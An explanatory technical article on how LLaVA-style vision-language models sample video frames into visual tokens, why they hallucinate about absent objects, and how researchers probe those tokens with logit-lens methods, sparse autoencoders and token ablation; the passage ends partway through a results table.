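# Video frames as tokens in vision-language models, and answers about things the video does not show

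## How a video becomes tokens in a language model

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes pictures or video together with text and produces text. For example, a user can upload a clip of a street, ask "What is the cyclist wearing?", and get a written answer. Many open vision-language models descend from LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), which Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). In LLaVA, a vision encoder, a network trained on images, turns the picture into a list of vectors, and a language model takes in those vectors along with the words of the question. Liu and colleagues built LLaVA for still images, and later models in the family treat a video as a sequence of a few still images.

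These models often describe things that the video does not contain. If a user asks for the colour of the car in a clip with no car, the model may well reply "red". This is a *false-premise question*, meaning one that assumes something absent from the video. The reply is a *hallucination*, which here means any answer or question that asserts something the video does not support. A model can also hallucinate without a false premise, for example by adding a dog when it describes an empty beach.

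One suspected cause is the *language prior*, meaning what the model expects from text alone. For example, many cars are red, so "red" is a decent guess when a question asks for a car's color, even without the video. Ok and Lee (2025), in *Do Video Language Models Really Know Where to Look?*, cite 87% accuracy on some image questions without any use of the images. A correct answer alone is therefore weak evidence that the model used the picture.

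Models can also hallucinate when they write question-answer pairs, which developers use to train and test other models. Because the model writes the question as well as the answer, the question itself can contain an unsupported claim. The model often writes these pairs without seeing the image or video. For LLaVA's training data, Liu and colleagues gave a text-only version of GPT-4 the captions of each image and the coordinates of its objects, and collected 158,000 samples this way. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Video Instruction Tuning with Synthetic Data*, had GPT-4o write the pairs for their LLaVA-Video-178K dataset from a caption of each video. If a caption wrongly mentions a dog, the model may write "What is the dog doing?", which fits the caption but assumes something false about the video.

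### From frames to visual tokens

A 30-second clip at 30 frames per second contains 900 frames, but a LLaVA-type model receives only a few of them. Choosing which ones is called *frame sampling*, and they are usually evenly spaced. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (An, Xie et al., 2026) reports that most open models of around 8 billion parameters keep 8 to 32 frames and discard the rest. A model that keeps eight frames from this clip never receives the other 892.

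The vision encoder then cuts each frame into small square patches. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes the encoder of LLaVA-1.5, the successor to the first LLaVA, as a version of CLIP (a network that learned to match pictures with their captions) that takes 336-pixel squares in 14-pixel patches, and lists the language model as Vicuna 1.5. Since 336 / 14 = 24, a frame becomes a grid of 24 × 24 = 576 patches, and the encoder produces one vector for each. The encoder also mixes information among all the patches, so the vector for a piece of road may carry information about the car standing on it.

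These vectors have the wrong size and statistics for a language model, so a small trained network, the *projector*, converts them. In the first LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix W, so that H = W · Z, where Z holds the encoder's vectors and H the converted ones, each as long as a word's vector. LLaVA-1.5 uses two layers. Each converted vector is a *visual token*, which stands for one patch and takes a place in the language model's input as a word token would. Liu and colleagues first trained the projector on 595,000 image-caption pairs with the encoder and language model frozen, then trained the projector and language model together. This training optimizes for the right text and doesn't require any visual token to resemble the vector of an actual word. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, still presents a strong encoder, a strong language model and a shallow bridge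 between them as the minimal template.

Video models usually add *pooling*, which merges neighbouring tokens. Averaging each 2 × 2 block shrinks the 24 × 24 grid to 12 × 12, or 144 tokens. The number of visual tokens is then

N = T × P

where T is the number of frames and P the number of tokens per frame. Eight pooled frames give 8 × 144 = 1,152 tokens. Without pooling they would give 4,608.

Existing models fall at different points on this scale. *Long Context Transfer from Language to Vision* (2025) lists LLaVA-NeXT-Video at 144 tokens per frame and at most 16 frames in training. That is up to 2,304 tokens, more than half of its language model's 4,000-token input. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' *LLaVA-OneVision* (2024), the encoder SigLIP (a relative of CLIP) turns a 384-pixel frame into 729 tokens, and interpolation reduces these to 196. LLaVA-Video, which Zhang and colleagues trained on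 their dataset, uses 169 tokens per frame after pooling, and *Enhancing Visual Token Representations for Video Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model's standard input as 64 frames.

| Model | Frames (T) | Tokens per frame (P) | Visual tokens (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, no pooling | 8 | 576 | 4,608 |
| Worked example, pooled | 8 | 144 | 1,152 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 16 | 144 | 2,304 |
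| LLaVA-OneVision | 32 | 196 | 6,272 |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 169 | 10,816 |

The main reason to keep N small is that the language model relates tokens to one another in pairs, so four times as many tokens means roughly sixteen times as many pairs.

### What falls between the frames

Eight frames sampled evenly from a 30-second clip are 30 / 8 = 3.75 seconds apart. If an event starts at a random moment and lasts d seconds, where d is less than 3.75, the probability that a sampled frame captures it is about d / 3.75. For a one-second event, that is about 0.27, so nearly three times in four the model receives no frame showing the event.

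The exact chance of catching the event depends a little on the sampler. One that always includes the first and last frames spreads eight frames over seven gaps of 4.3 seconds. Two of those frames fall at the very edges of the clip, where they are of little use, so the chance drops to about 0.21. More frames help a lot on short clips. With 32, the gap falls below a second and a one-second event is almost certain to be caught. Over a ten-minute video, the same 32 frames are almost 19 seconds apart, and the chance is about 1 in 19. Even a frame that catches the event may not show what happened. A still of a hand on a door handle, for example, doesn't show whether the door is opening or closing.

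*LLaVA-Mini* (2025) reports, using a soccer video as its example, that a model that takes only eight frames can miss the key ones and hallucinate as a result. Similarly, if one frame shows a full glass on a table and the next shows broken glass on the floor, a model might say that someone knocked the glass over, which is often true even though neither frame shows it.

Sampling also makes it less clear what counts as an absent event. If a cat crosses the room between two sampled frames, the model receives the same input as it would if there had been no cat. The reply "there is no cat" is then wrong about the video, though reasonable given the frames. If the model instead confidently describes the cat, it is right about the video, but nothing in the frames supports the description.

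### Layers, attention and the causal mask

The language model receives the frames and the text as one sequence. In LLaVA-1.5, as *LLaVA-Mini* describes it, a fixed system prompt comes first, then the visual tokens, then the user's question. The sequence passes through a stack of layers, around thirty in a model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer outputs one vector for every token, called the token's *hidden state* at that layer.

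A layer changes hidden states in two steps. First, *attention* mixes information from other tokens into each token, using weights that the layer computes for every pair. Then a small network transforms each token separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so the frames can affect the answer only through attention.

After the last layer, an output layer converts the hidden state of the final token into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The model picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. For an answer made of tokens a₁ to a_L, visual input v and question q, this gives the formula that Liu and colleagues use in training:

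p(a | v, q) = p(a₁ | v, q) × p(a₂ | v, q, a₁) × … × p(a_L | v, q, a₁, …, a_(L−1))

The visual input appears in every factor, but the formula doesn't require the factors to vary with it. A model that produced the same probabilities for every video would also satisfy the equation, and its answers would come purely from the language prior. Each word also depends on the words before it, so once the answer contains "The red car", the model predicts the rest of the sentence partly from that phrase.

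The language model's *causal mask* prevents each token from attending to later tokens. At each layer, the hidden state at position i depends only on the previous layer's hidden states at positions 1 to i, and therefore only on input tokens 1 to i. When the frames precede the question, the question cannot affect the frames' hidden states. These are the same whether the user asks about a car or a dog, so software can compute them once and reuse them for every question about the clip.

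If a researcher finds clear signs of a car in the visual tokens' hidden states, the model encoded that information from the frames. Whether the answer used it depends on later computation at the question and answer positions, where attention may or may not retrieve it. Anything the answer takes from the frames has to come from the visual hidden states, but examining them can't show what determined the answer, since they would have been identical under a different question with a different answer.

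This argument holds only when the frames come before the question. In training the first LLaVA, Liu and colleagues randomly placed the image before or after the first question. When the question comes first, it can affect how the model processes the visual tokens. A system prompt placed before the frames can also affect this processing, wherever the question goes. If the software uses the question to choose frames, the mask still keeps the visual tokens from attending to a later question, but the tokens differ between questions because the frames differ.

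The mask also applies between frames, so tokens from the eighth frame can draw on the first, but not the other way around. The vision encoder doesn't have this restriction. Most LLaVA-type encoders process each frame alone, but the one in *LLaVA-OneVision-2* lets patches from a group of frames exchange information in both directions before the language model receives anything.

### Fitting more video in

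Because N = T × P, a model can take more frames within the same token budget by using fewer tokens per frame. *SlowFast-LLaVA* (2024) combines detailed and coarse frames with no extra training. It takes, for example, eight frames at the full 24 × 24 tokens for detail, plus many more frames pooled down to 4 × 4 to follow the course of events. One detailed frame uses as many tokens as 36 coarse ones. LLaVA-Mini uses one token per frame, which lets it take a frame every second, so a 30-second clip uses 30 tokens.

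Other methods remove tokens selectively. *Tango* (2026) describes several, including VisionZip, which keeps the tokens that receive the most attention in the vision encoder and merges the others by similarity, and DART, which starts from a few pivot tokens and keeps adding tokens that differ from those it already has. Accuracy drops noticeably, but less than one might expect. In a comparison in *Enhancing Visual Token Representations for Video Large Language Models*, LLaVA-Video-7B scored 63.3% on the benchmark Video-MME with all its tokens, and between 58.3% and 60.1% when four such methods kept 30% of them. On EgoSchema, a set of questions about three-minute first-person videos, its score fell from 57.3% to between 50.9% and 53.0%. Most of the discarded tokens may have been redundant, or many of the questions may never have needed them, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

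A more direct approach is to give the language model a longer input. LongVA and LongVILA accept 128 frames. *From Frames to Clips* (2025) lists LongVA at 52.6% on Video-MME, where videos average 17 minutes, and a LLaVA-NeXT model with eight frames at 49.5%. These are different models, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the extra frames. The eight-frame score is more surprising, because pictures taken about two minutes apart were enough to get nearly half the questions right, while guessing among the four options would score 25%. Some of those questions presumably need only the general setting of the video, and the language prior may supply some of the other correct answers.

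Query-based selection keeps N the same and tries to pick better frames. *CRAFT* (2026), for example, takes candidate frames at a fixed rate, encodes each frame with CLIP's image encoder and the question with CLIP's text encoder, and scores the frame by the similarity of the two vectors. It then balances high scores against coverage of the whole timeline. Scoring every frame of a very long video takes a lot of computation, so a common shortcut is to thin out the frames first. *FOCUS* (2025) argues that this can discard the frames the method is meant to find, and instead treats selection as a problem of exploration under a limited budget. *From Frames to Clips* selects short clips instead of single frames.

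Codec-based tokenization uses a video's compression data to select patches, instead of always taking whole frames. Codecs such as H.264 store an occasional complete picture and, for the frames in between, mainly how blocks moved and the differences that movement doesn't account for. These in-between frames take more bytes when the codec can't easily predict them from their neighbours. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* uses the byte counts to divide the video into groups of frames. It divides the total bytes of all the predicted frames by the desired number of groups to get a quota, then closes each group roughly when its running total reaches that quota, subject to a minimum and maximum length. Groups are therefore shorter where the video changes more. From each group, the model takes one complete picture plus the patches with the most motion and unexplained change, which are packed together into further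 pictures. The projector and language model are unchanged.

An, Xie and colleagues compared this codec method with evenly spaced frames in the same model at matched budgets. The gain was largest for questions about when something happens. The average score rose from 35.5 to 45.2 on three benchmarks that ask for the start and end of an event, and from 37.9 to 55.2 on JumpScore, where the model must list the time of every jump in 189 jump-rope videos. On long-video question answering, the gain was only 1 to 3 points. More frames also closed the gap and sometimes reversed it. On the Charades-STA benchmark, the codec method scored 42.4 against 17.4 for even spacing with a budget of four frames, but 49.9 against 53.1 with 32. Even spacing remained better for following a trajectory and for small static details. The model had also trained on somewhat more codec input than sampled video, which might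 account for part of the codec method's advantage.

### Whether CLIP-based selection finds the useful frames

Query-based selection is based on the assumption that frames similar to the question help to answer it. Ok and Lee tested this on video, with models from three families and a budget of 32 frames. On EgoSchema, they gave LLaVA-OneVision-7B the frames that SigLIP scored highest for the question, and then the frames that it scored lowest. Accuracy was 55.6% with the highest-scoring frames and 56.2% with the lowest, a difference of three questions out of 500. Evenly spaced frames did better than both, at 62.2%. For another model, VideoLLaMA3-7B, accuracy was 44.6% with the highest-scoring frames and 53.0% with the lowest, a gap that Ok and Lee do not explain.

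The encoder can tell frames apart when it is given suitable text. When Ok and Lee scored frames against the answer instead of the question, LLaVA-OneVision-7B reached 68.8% with the best-scoring frames and 38.0% with the worst. They attribute this to CLIP and SigLIP having learned from captions, which name things, whereas a question has "what" or "who" where the useful word would be. That seems right, but frames that match the correct answer's wording might also steer the model toward that option. In practice, nobody can select frames by the answer.

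Ok and Lee slid a 32-frame window along each video and took the best window for each question, which gave 80.0% accuracy. This probably overstates what a perfect frame selector could achieve. A three-minute video at one frame per second yields about twenty windows, and if "best" means a window on which the model happened to answer correctly, some of those correct answers are luck. On MVBench and NExTQA, whose videos last under a minute, LLaVA-OneVision-7B did almost exactly as well with SigLIP's lowest-scoring frames as with its highest-scoring ones. The best window still raised accuracy over evenly spaced frames, from 56.5% to 66.0% on MVBench and from 79.4% to 83.2% on NExTQA.

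These results are evidence against ranking frames by raw similarity. Ok and Lee did not test methods such as CRAFT, which also enforce coverage of the timeline, so the results are weaker evidence about those. All their questions were also multiple-choice, and each had a correct option. If a question had a false premise, such as a car in a video without one, a selector would still return the frames that look most like a car, because some frames always rank highest.

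## Reading words off visual tokens

Researchers can describe a visual token in words by comparing it with vectors whose meaning they know, even if the token does not resemble any word's vector. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) shows that the common methods, called lenses, all score the token's hidden state against a set of reference vectors, keep the few with the highest scores, and return the corresponding words. The lenses differ mainly in where the reference vectors come from.

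### Where the words come from

The *embedding lens* takes its reference vectors from the input end of the language model, where every vocabulary entry has a fixed vector. It scores a hidden state h against a word vector w by cosine similarity:

cos(h, w) = (h · w) / (|h| × |w|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens are often 10 to 100 times as long as text tokens, so ignoring length is useful here.

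The *logit lens*, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed for text models in 2020, works from the output end. The model normally uses its output layer only on the final token, after the last layer, but the logit lens applies it to any token at any layer:

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the hidden state as the model does before its output layer. The output matrix W has one row per vocabulary entry, so multiplying W by the rescaled state gives each entry a score. Softmax then raises e to each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives this calculation for visual tokens.

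Suppose the vocabulary had only three words, and a token from a patch of fur scored 4 for "dog", 2 for "grass" and 0 for "lamp". The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add to 63.0, so the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Scores of −6, −8 and −10 would give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. A probability of 0.87 therefore means that "dog" scored higher than the other words, but the token may still be a poor match for all three.

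The output layer also learned to predict the next word, which isn't the same as naming what is at the current position. Krojer and colleagues applied the logit lens to an image patch showing the written word "couch" and got "potato". *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that late-layer readings of image patches are often commas, articles or prepositions, and that subtracting a component typical of text brings out words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* found that readings in LLaVA generally improve with depth. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the tokens for a photographed plate yield nothing useful in the early layers, then "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward.

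*LatentLens* takes its reference vectors from inside the language model. Krojer and colleagues ran 2.99 million short captions from the Visual Genome dataset through each language model as plain text and stored the words' hidden states at eight layers, keeping at most 20 examples per vocabulary entry at each layer. To describe a visual token, they find the stored states with the highest cosine similarity to it. A token from a picture of a tower might match the state of "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". Because of the causal mask, that state carries information from the words before "clocks", so the description includes the whole phrase. When the researchers checked 50 successful matches by hand, the preceding words improved the description in 64% of cases and were misleading in 8%.

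### The LatentLens results

Krojer and colleagues tested 15 models, all on still images. They built nine of them by pairing each of three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo, Qwen2 and Llama 3) with each of three vision encoders, and trained only the projector, on detailed captions. The encoders were CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, the last of which learned from images without any text. The other six models were existing releases, including LLaVA-1.5-7B.

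For each of the nine models they built, the researchers took 100 patches from 100 images and read them at nine layers. GPT-5 then judged whether any of a lens's top five words fitted the patch. The researchers also labelled 1,020 cases themselves, and GPT-5's judgements matched their labels in 84.4% of those cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

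| Lens | Reference vectors | Visual tokens judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | Input word vectors | 32% |
| Logit lens | Rows of the output matrix | 24% |
| LatentLens | Hidden states of words in captions | 68% |

These are averages over all models and layers, and individual results vary widely. With LatentLens, most of the nine purpose-built models stayed between 60% and 85% at every layer. Among the released models, Molmo-7B-D averaged 86%, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 55% to 62%, and LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B averaged only 33% to 35%. So the paper's main claim, that most visual tokens are interpretable in every model at every layer, seems too strong for the last two.

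The logit lens's results depend heavily on layer depth. They stayed below 25% in the early layers of the purpose-built models but reached 60% to 80% in the late layers of those based on OLMo. Krojer and colleagues also tried the *tuned lens*, which adds a small trained correction at each layer before the output matrix. It barely helped in one of four models and made the readings worse in the other three.

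### Why early visual tokens resemble middle-layer text

LatentLens can match a visual token with text from any stored layer, so it also shows which stage of text processing the token most resembles. In OLMo with SigLIP, visual tokens at the input mostly matched text from layer 8 rather than from the earliest layers. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, the best matches came from layer 16, whichever layer the visual token was taken from. Krojer and colleagues call this the *Mid-Layer Leap*. They also found it in all six released models, although in Qwen2-VL-7B the jump was only to layer 4. The layer numbers are approximate because the reference pool skips most layers.

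The likely explanation is that visual tokens already contain context when they enter the language model. The input vector for "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about money, and the hidden states differ only after attention has mixed in the surrounding words. A visual token has already been through the vision encoder, where patches exchange information. In the purpose-built models, visual tokens then changed relatively little. Their cosine similarity to their own input state often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, while for text tokens it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. The context added by the encoder would also explain why the embedding lens does badly, since it compares visual tokens with words that have no context yet.

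*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It sorts visual tokens into "sink", "dead" and "alive", and finds that only the alive ones, about 60% of the input, carry meaning specific to the image. Alive tokens already encode objects, colours and written text before the language model processes them, and they align better with its intermediate layers than with its input vectors.

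This account can't be complete for video. If the encoder processes each frame separately, a visual token at the input has no information about what changed since the previous frame. Any word for motion across frames that a lens finds in that token has to be a guess from a single frame. Actual evidence of the motion can only enter later, through the language model's attention.

### How much of the 68% could be luck

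The judge's rule is lenient. One fitting word out of five is enough, and the box shown to GPT-5 covers the patch plus its eight neighbours. Under the instructions, a word can also pass as "abstract" if it is "semantically related to the region or the whole image context", or as "global" if it names something elsewhere in the picture. For a patch of sky above a beach, "holiday" and "sand" would both pass.

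Across ten of the models, 65% of the accepted words were concrete, meaning they named something visible in the box, while 19% were abstract and 16% global. If those shares also applied to the tokens with accepted words, about 44% of all visual tokens would have a concrete description. The true figure is probably higher, since one token can have accepted words of several kinds.

A more basic worry is that a nearest neighbour always exists. LatentLens returns five words for any vector at all, even pure noise, and because its pool comes from image captions, those words will often be things like "white" or "tree" that fit a good many photos. The obvious baseline would be to give the judge random caption words for the same patches. Krojer and colleagues have two results that come close to this, both with OLMo and CLIP:

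- After only 100 training steps, when the projector had learned very little, about 12% of tokens counted as interpretable. They describe this as near-random.
- When they trained the projector to answer only "top" or "bottom" to questions about where an object is, the share was 38%, against 72% after caption training. The words that still passed were the same few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside".

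I give more weight to the second result because it shows that a projector can reach 38% with hardly any specific descriptions. The 72% is well above that baseline, but the 33% to 35% for the two largest LLaVA and Qwen models is below it. However, a baseline measured on one model may not apply to another.

The leniency applies to all three lenses, so it doesn't obviously explain why LatentLens scores highest. The candidate words might explain part of the gap. LatentLens supplies whole words from photo captions, whereas the other two lenses draw on the full vocabulary, which includes word fragments, punctuation and bits of code. Limiting all three to words that occur in the captions would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of reference vectors. LatentLens still scored 58% on three models with a random thousandth of its pool, against 72% with the full pool. Krojer and colleagues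 take this to mean that a smaller pool makes descriptions coarser without making tokens uninterpretable. It also means that the judge often accepts coarse descriptions.

### A test with absent objects

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, reran LatentLens with the same judge on still images and four models: Qwen3-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Molmo2-O-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, some of the nearest neighbours were blank spaces, which had high similarity but no meaning, so they had to filter them out.

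Feucht and colleagues' own method, the *verbalization lens*, starts from the attention heads (parallel attention units within a layer) that the model uses to read text in images. It adds up the weights of these heads to form a single matrix, applies the matrix to a hidden state, and then uses the ordinary logit lens. On LLaVA-NeXT-34B it scored 40.5 points higher than LatentLens on average, so the low LatentLens score for that model probably reflects a weakness of LatentLens. On the other models it was about as good or better. It also produces sensible words at layer 0, where the plain logit lens mostly returns noise, so information may be present even when a lens doesn't reveal it.

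They also ran a test that bears more directly on hallucination. For each of 51 to 56 common object types, depending on the model, they took images that contained the object and random images that did not, usually 512 of each. They recorded the highest probability each lens gave the object's name anywhere in the image. The verbalization lens separated the two groups almost perfectly, while the plain logit lens did less well, particularly in early layers. This is better evidence than the judge's scores because the verbalization lens could have failed by giving high probabilities to absent objects, and it mostly didn't.

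Location was much less reliable. Feucht and colleagues measured how well the patches with a high probability for an object overlapped its true outline, where 1 would be perfect. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the verbalization lens scored 0.19, compared with 0.17 for the same number of randomly chosen heads. One possible reason is that vision encoders sometimes store information about the whole image in an arbitrary patch. If so, the word "dog" on a patch is decent evidence that there is a dog somewhere in the picture, but weaker evidence that it is in that spot.

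Neither LatentLens study used video. Researchers have applied the logit lens to video models, where spatial words appear in earlier layers than temporal ones. The absent-object test would still be worth repeating on sampled frames, because a blurred or half-hidden object in a single frame is a harder case than an object in these datasets' clear photos.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single visual token may encode a dog, brown fur and the edge of a sofa all at once. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small trained network that tries to split such a hidden state into separate features. It approximates the hidden state x as

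x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

where b is a fixed offset, each d is a learned direction standing for one feature, and each z is how active that feature is. The number of features m is typically 10 to 100 times the length of x, but for any given token nearly all the z values are zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and either penalizes active features or keeps only the strongest few. The features come out without names, so a person or a language model has to look at what activates each one and write a label.

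*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) reused autoencoders that others had trained and labelled on text, because labelling visual features is difficult. After ordinary LLaVA-style training on images, visual tokens fitted the text features only in the last layers of Gemma 2 models and in no layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Kravets and colleagues therefore added the autoencoder's reconstruction error to the projector's training loss, which pushes the projector to produce tokens that the text features can describe. For Gemma-2-2B with DINOv2, this roughly tripled how often at least one of the three most active features had a label that matched something in the image.

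That result shows what a projector can learn, but it is weaker evidence about existing models, because the training changed the tokens that the researchers then read. The vision encoder also mattered a lot. In Gemma-2-2B, the token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay inside that object's box 93% of the time with DINOv2, but only 20% with CLIP. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP, which is another reason to be careful about reading its patches as a map of the scene.

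Other work casts doubt on whether the features mean what their labels suggest. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on image patches from three vision encoders, with no language model involved. They then had a language model infer each feature's meaning from captions of the patches and predict how active the feature would be on other images. The autoencoders' reconstructions explained 89% to 99% of the variance, but the correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged only 0.02 to 0.43, depending on the setup. The labels do carry some information, since shuffling the captions lowered the correlation in one setup from about 0.35 to −0.01. The captions also discard visual detail, which could make a clear feature look unclear. A more troubling result is that the usual measures of interpretability mostly gave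 conflicting results about which autoencoders were good.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the kind of random baseline that LatentLens lacks, though on text models. Autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. On artificial data with known features, three of four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. A plausible label and a good reconstruction are therefore weak evidence that the model uses a feature.

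*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) studies two vision encoders, DINOv2 and VideoMAE, on video, again without a language model. A standard autoencoder treats each patch of each frame separately and keeps only its 64 strongest features. A small change between frames can push a feature out of the top 64, so a feature for a pushing hand may be active in frame 3, vanish in frame 4 and return in frame 6, even though the hand stays in view. With DINOv2, the correlation between consecutive frames was 0.435 for the raw vectors but 0.277 for the autoencoder's features. Training the autoencoder to keep neighbouring frames similar raised this to as much as 0.462, but made its reconstructions somewhat less accurate. So if a label disappears for a frame, the cause may be the autoencoder rather than a change in the video.

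### Present in the tokens, or used in the answer

A successful reading shows that information about an object is present in the visual tokens, but not that the model used it to answer. Because of the causal mask, the readings stay the same whatever question follows, so they can't explain why a model gets one question about a plate right and another wrong.

Krojer and colleagues say that they did not study how their readings relate to the model's behaviour, but the relation appears loose in their results. Although Llama 3 had more interpretable tokens with DINOv2 than with SigLIP (77% against 62%), its captions were much worse (4.5 out of 10 against 7.0). Readable tokens therefore did not guarantee an accurate description, possibly because DINOv2 provides less of what a caption needs.

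Changing the tokens gives stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues used their lens in reverse on a photo of an ant, replacing the "ant" direction in the visual tokens with "iPod", and Qwen3-VL-2B described an iPod resting on a plant stem. When Kravets and colleagues subtracted the "cat" feature from a photo of a cat on a couch, their model described a person in a red scarf sitting there instead. The edits show that a model's descriptions can depend on these directions, but both edits were artificial, and the first added "iPod" at four times the original strength of "ant". If a lens finds "car" in the frames and the model says that the car is red, the colour may still have come from the language prior.

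## Removing and replacing an object's tokens

To find out whether an answer depends on particular visual tokens, researchers can change those tokens and ask the question again. In *token ablation*, they replace chosen tokens with uninformative ones. Suppose a model answers "book" to "What is on the bench?", and the answer changes when researchers replace the book's tokens but not when they replace the same number of other tokens. That is good evidence that the answer depended on the book's tokens.

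### Why researchers use an average vector

Deleting the tokens would be simpler, but it also shortens the sequence and moves the remaining patches up to fill the gap, so the model may misjudge which patches are neighbours. Replacing the tokens with zeros keeps every patch in its place. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, for text models, that zero is an arbitrary value, and there is no reason to expect a model to treat it as neutral.

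The usual choice is the average visual token over thousands of unrelated images. If S is the set of tokens to replace and ē is the average, token i becomes

e′ᵢ = ē if i is in S, and e′ᵢ = eᵢ otherwise

The average keeps what visual tokens have in common and loses what varies from image to image. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives this as an advantage of averages in text models too, and adds that averages stay closer to the values a model normally handles.

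Replacing tokens with an average vector can still mislead the model. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement does damage. It deletes information the model needed, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure, but it can also "spoof" the model by inserting false or incoherent information. In the small text model GPT-2, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage to each component. For the median component, this replacement did a third as much damage as the average vector and a ninth as much as zeros. Those components were parts of the network rather than visual tokens, so the exact fractions don't apply here. But a vision-language model has probably never seen a solid block of identical average vectors in training, and some of the lost accuracy may come from that unfamiliar input.

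### The original test on still images

The design comes from *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, in which Clement Neo and colleagues (2024) studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and a smaller relative, LLaVA-Phi. They chose simple photos in which one target object covered about 2% to 4% of the picture. To exclude objects that the model could guess from the setting, they hid each object with noise and kept only the photos where the model then failed to identify it. The replacement vector was an average over 50,000 images from ImageNet, a large photo collection.

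Neo and colleagues then asked for a description of the image, asked "Is there a [object] in this image?", and, for 100 hand-picked images, asked questions such as "What is on the bed?". When they replaced the object's tokens and a ring of adjacent ones, about 33 of 576 tokens, LLaVA-1.5 lost 72% of its correct answers in the descriptions, 51% in the yes/no test and 87% on the questions about the hand-picked images. When they replaced 40 random tokens, it lost 2%, 0% and 0%. When they replaced the 40 tokens that a gradient-based method ranked as most important for answering "yes", it lost 49%, 36% and 50%, still less than when they replaced the object's own region.

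When the ring of adjacent tokens was left in place, the losses were only 33%, 15% and 33%, so those tokens must also carry information about the object. Some of these figures may come from a small sample. In the description and yes/no tests, LLaVA-1.5's percentages for the object's tokens are all multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 images rather than the 4,318 that passed the filter. LLaVA-Phi's figures are more finely spaced, which implies more images, and its losses were even larger.

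They also applied the logit lens to 170 photos with larger objects. At each photo's best layer (layer 26 of 33 on average), the object's name was the top word for 23.7% of the object's patches. This measure is strict because a sweater patch that yields part of the word "diamond", for the sweater's pattern, counts as a miss. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the share was only 6.5%.

In one side result, the lens returned numbers for some background patches, perhaps a count of the apples in a photo. Replacing those patches' tokens didn't change the model's description, and the lens still returned the numbers afterwards.

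The main result also holds on a newer model. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) asked InternVL-3.5-8B to list the objects in a photo. It included the target 83% of the time with all tokens intact, 33% after they replaced the target's tokens, and 83% after they replaced 8% of all tokens at random. They also copied some of an object's tokens into the patches around it, and when they asked for a box around the object, the box grew to match. This avoids much of the worry about damaged inputs, because damage alone would not be expected to produce a correctly enlarged box.

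### The same test on video

*CircuitProbe* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) repeated the test on video. Its questions come from *STAR* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of about 60,000 questions generated by filling templates with annotations of everyday indoor activities. *CircuitProbe* used STAR's interaction questions, which ask what a person did, and its sequence questions, which ask what the person did before or after something else. It left out the other two types, which ask what will happen next and what would be possible.

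For each video, the researchers picked four frames that clearly showed the object and the action, so the results don't cover events that fall between sampled frames. About 641 samples remained after filtering. For open questions, such as "Which object did the person throw in the video?", they started the model's reply with "The object is" and checked the next token. The yes/no questions asked whether the object was in the video. The vector that replaced the object's tokens was an average over 10,000 ImageNet images.

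The experiments used LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, each in one version trained on images only (I) and one trained on images and video (V). The object had an average of 304 tokens in LLaVA-NeXT, 404 in LLaVA-OneVision, and 354 across the two.

| Model | Object replaced, open | Object replaced, yes/no | Object plus two rings, open | 900 random tokens, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-I | 18.1% | 45.9% | 9.3% | 89.4% |
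| LLaVA-NeXT-V | 17.3% | 62.3% | 7.4% | 89.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-I | 40.5% | 67.9% | 30.9% | 85.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-V | 60.8% | 78.8% | 51.7% | 90.4% |

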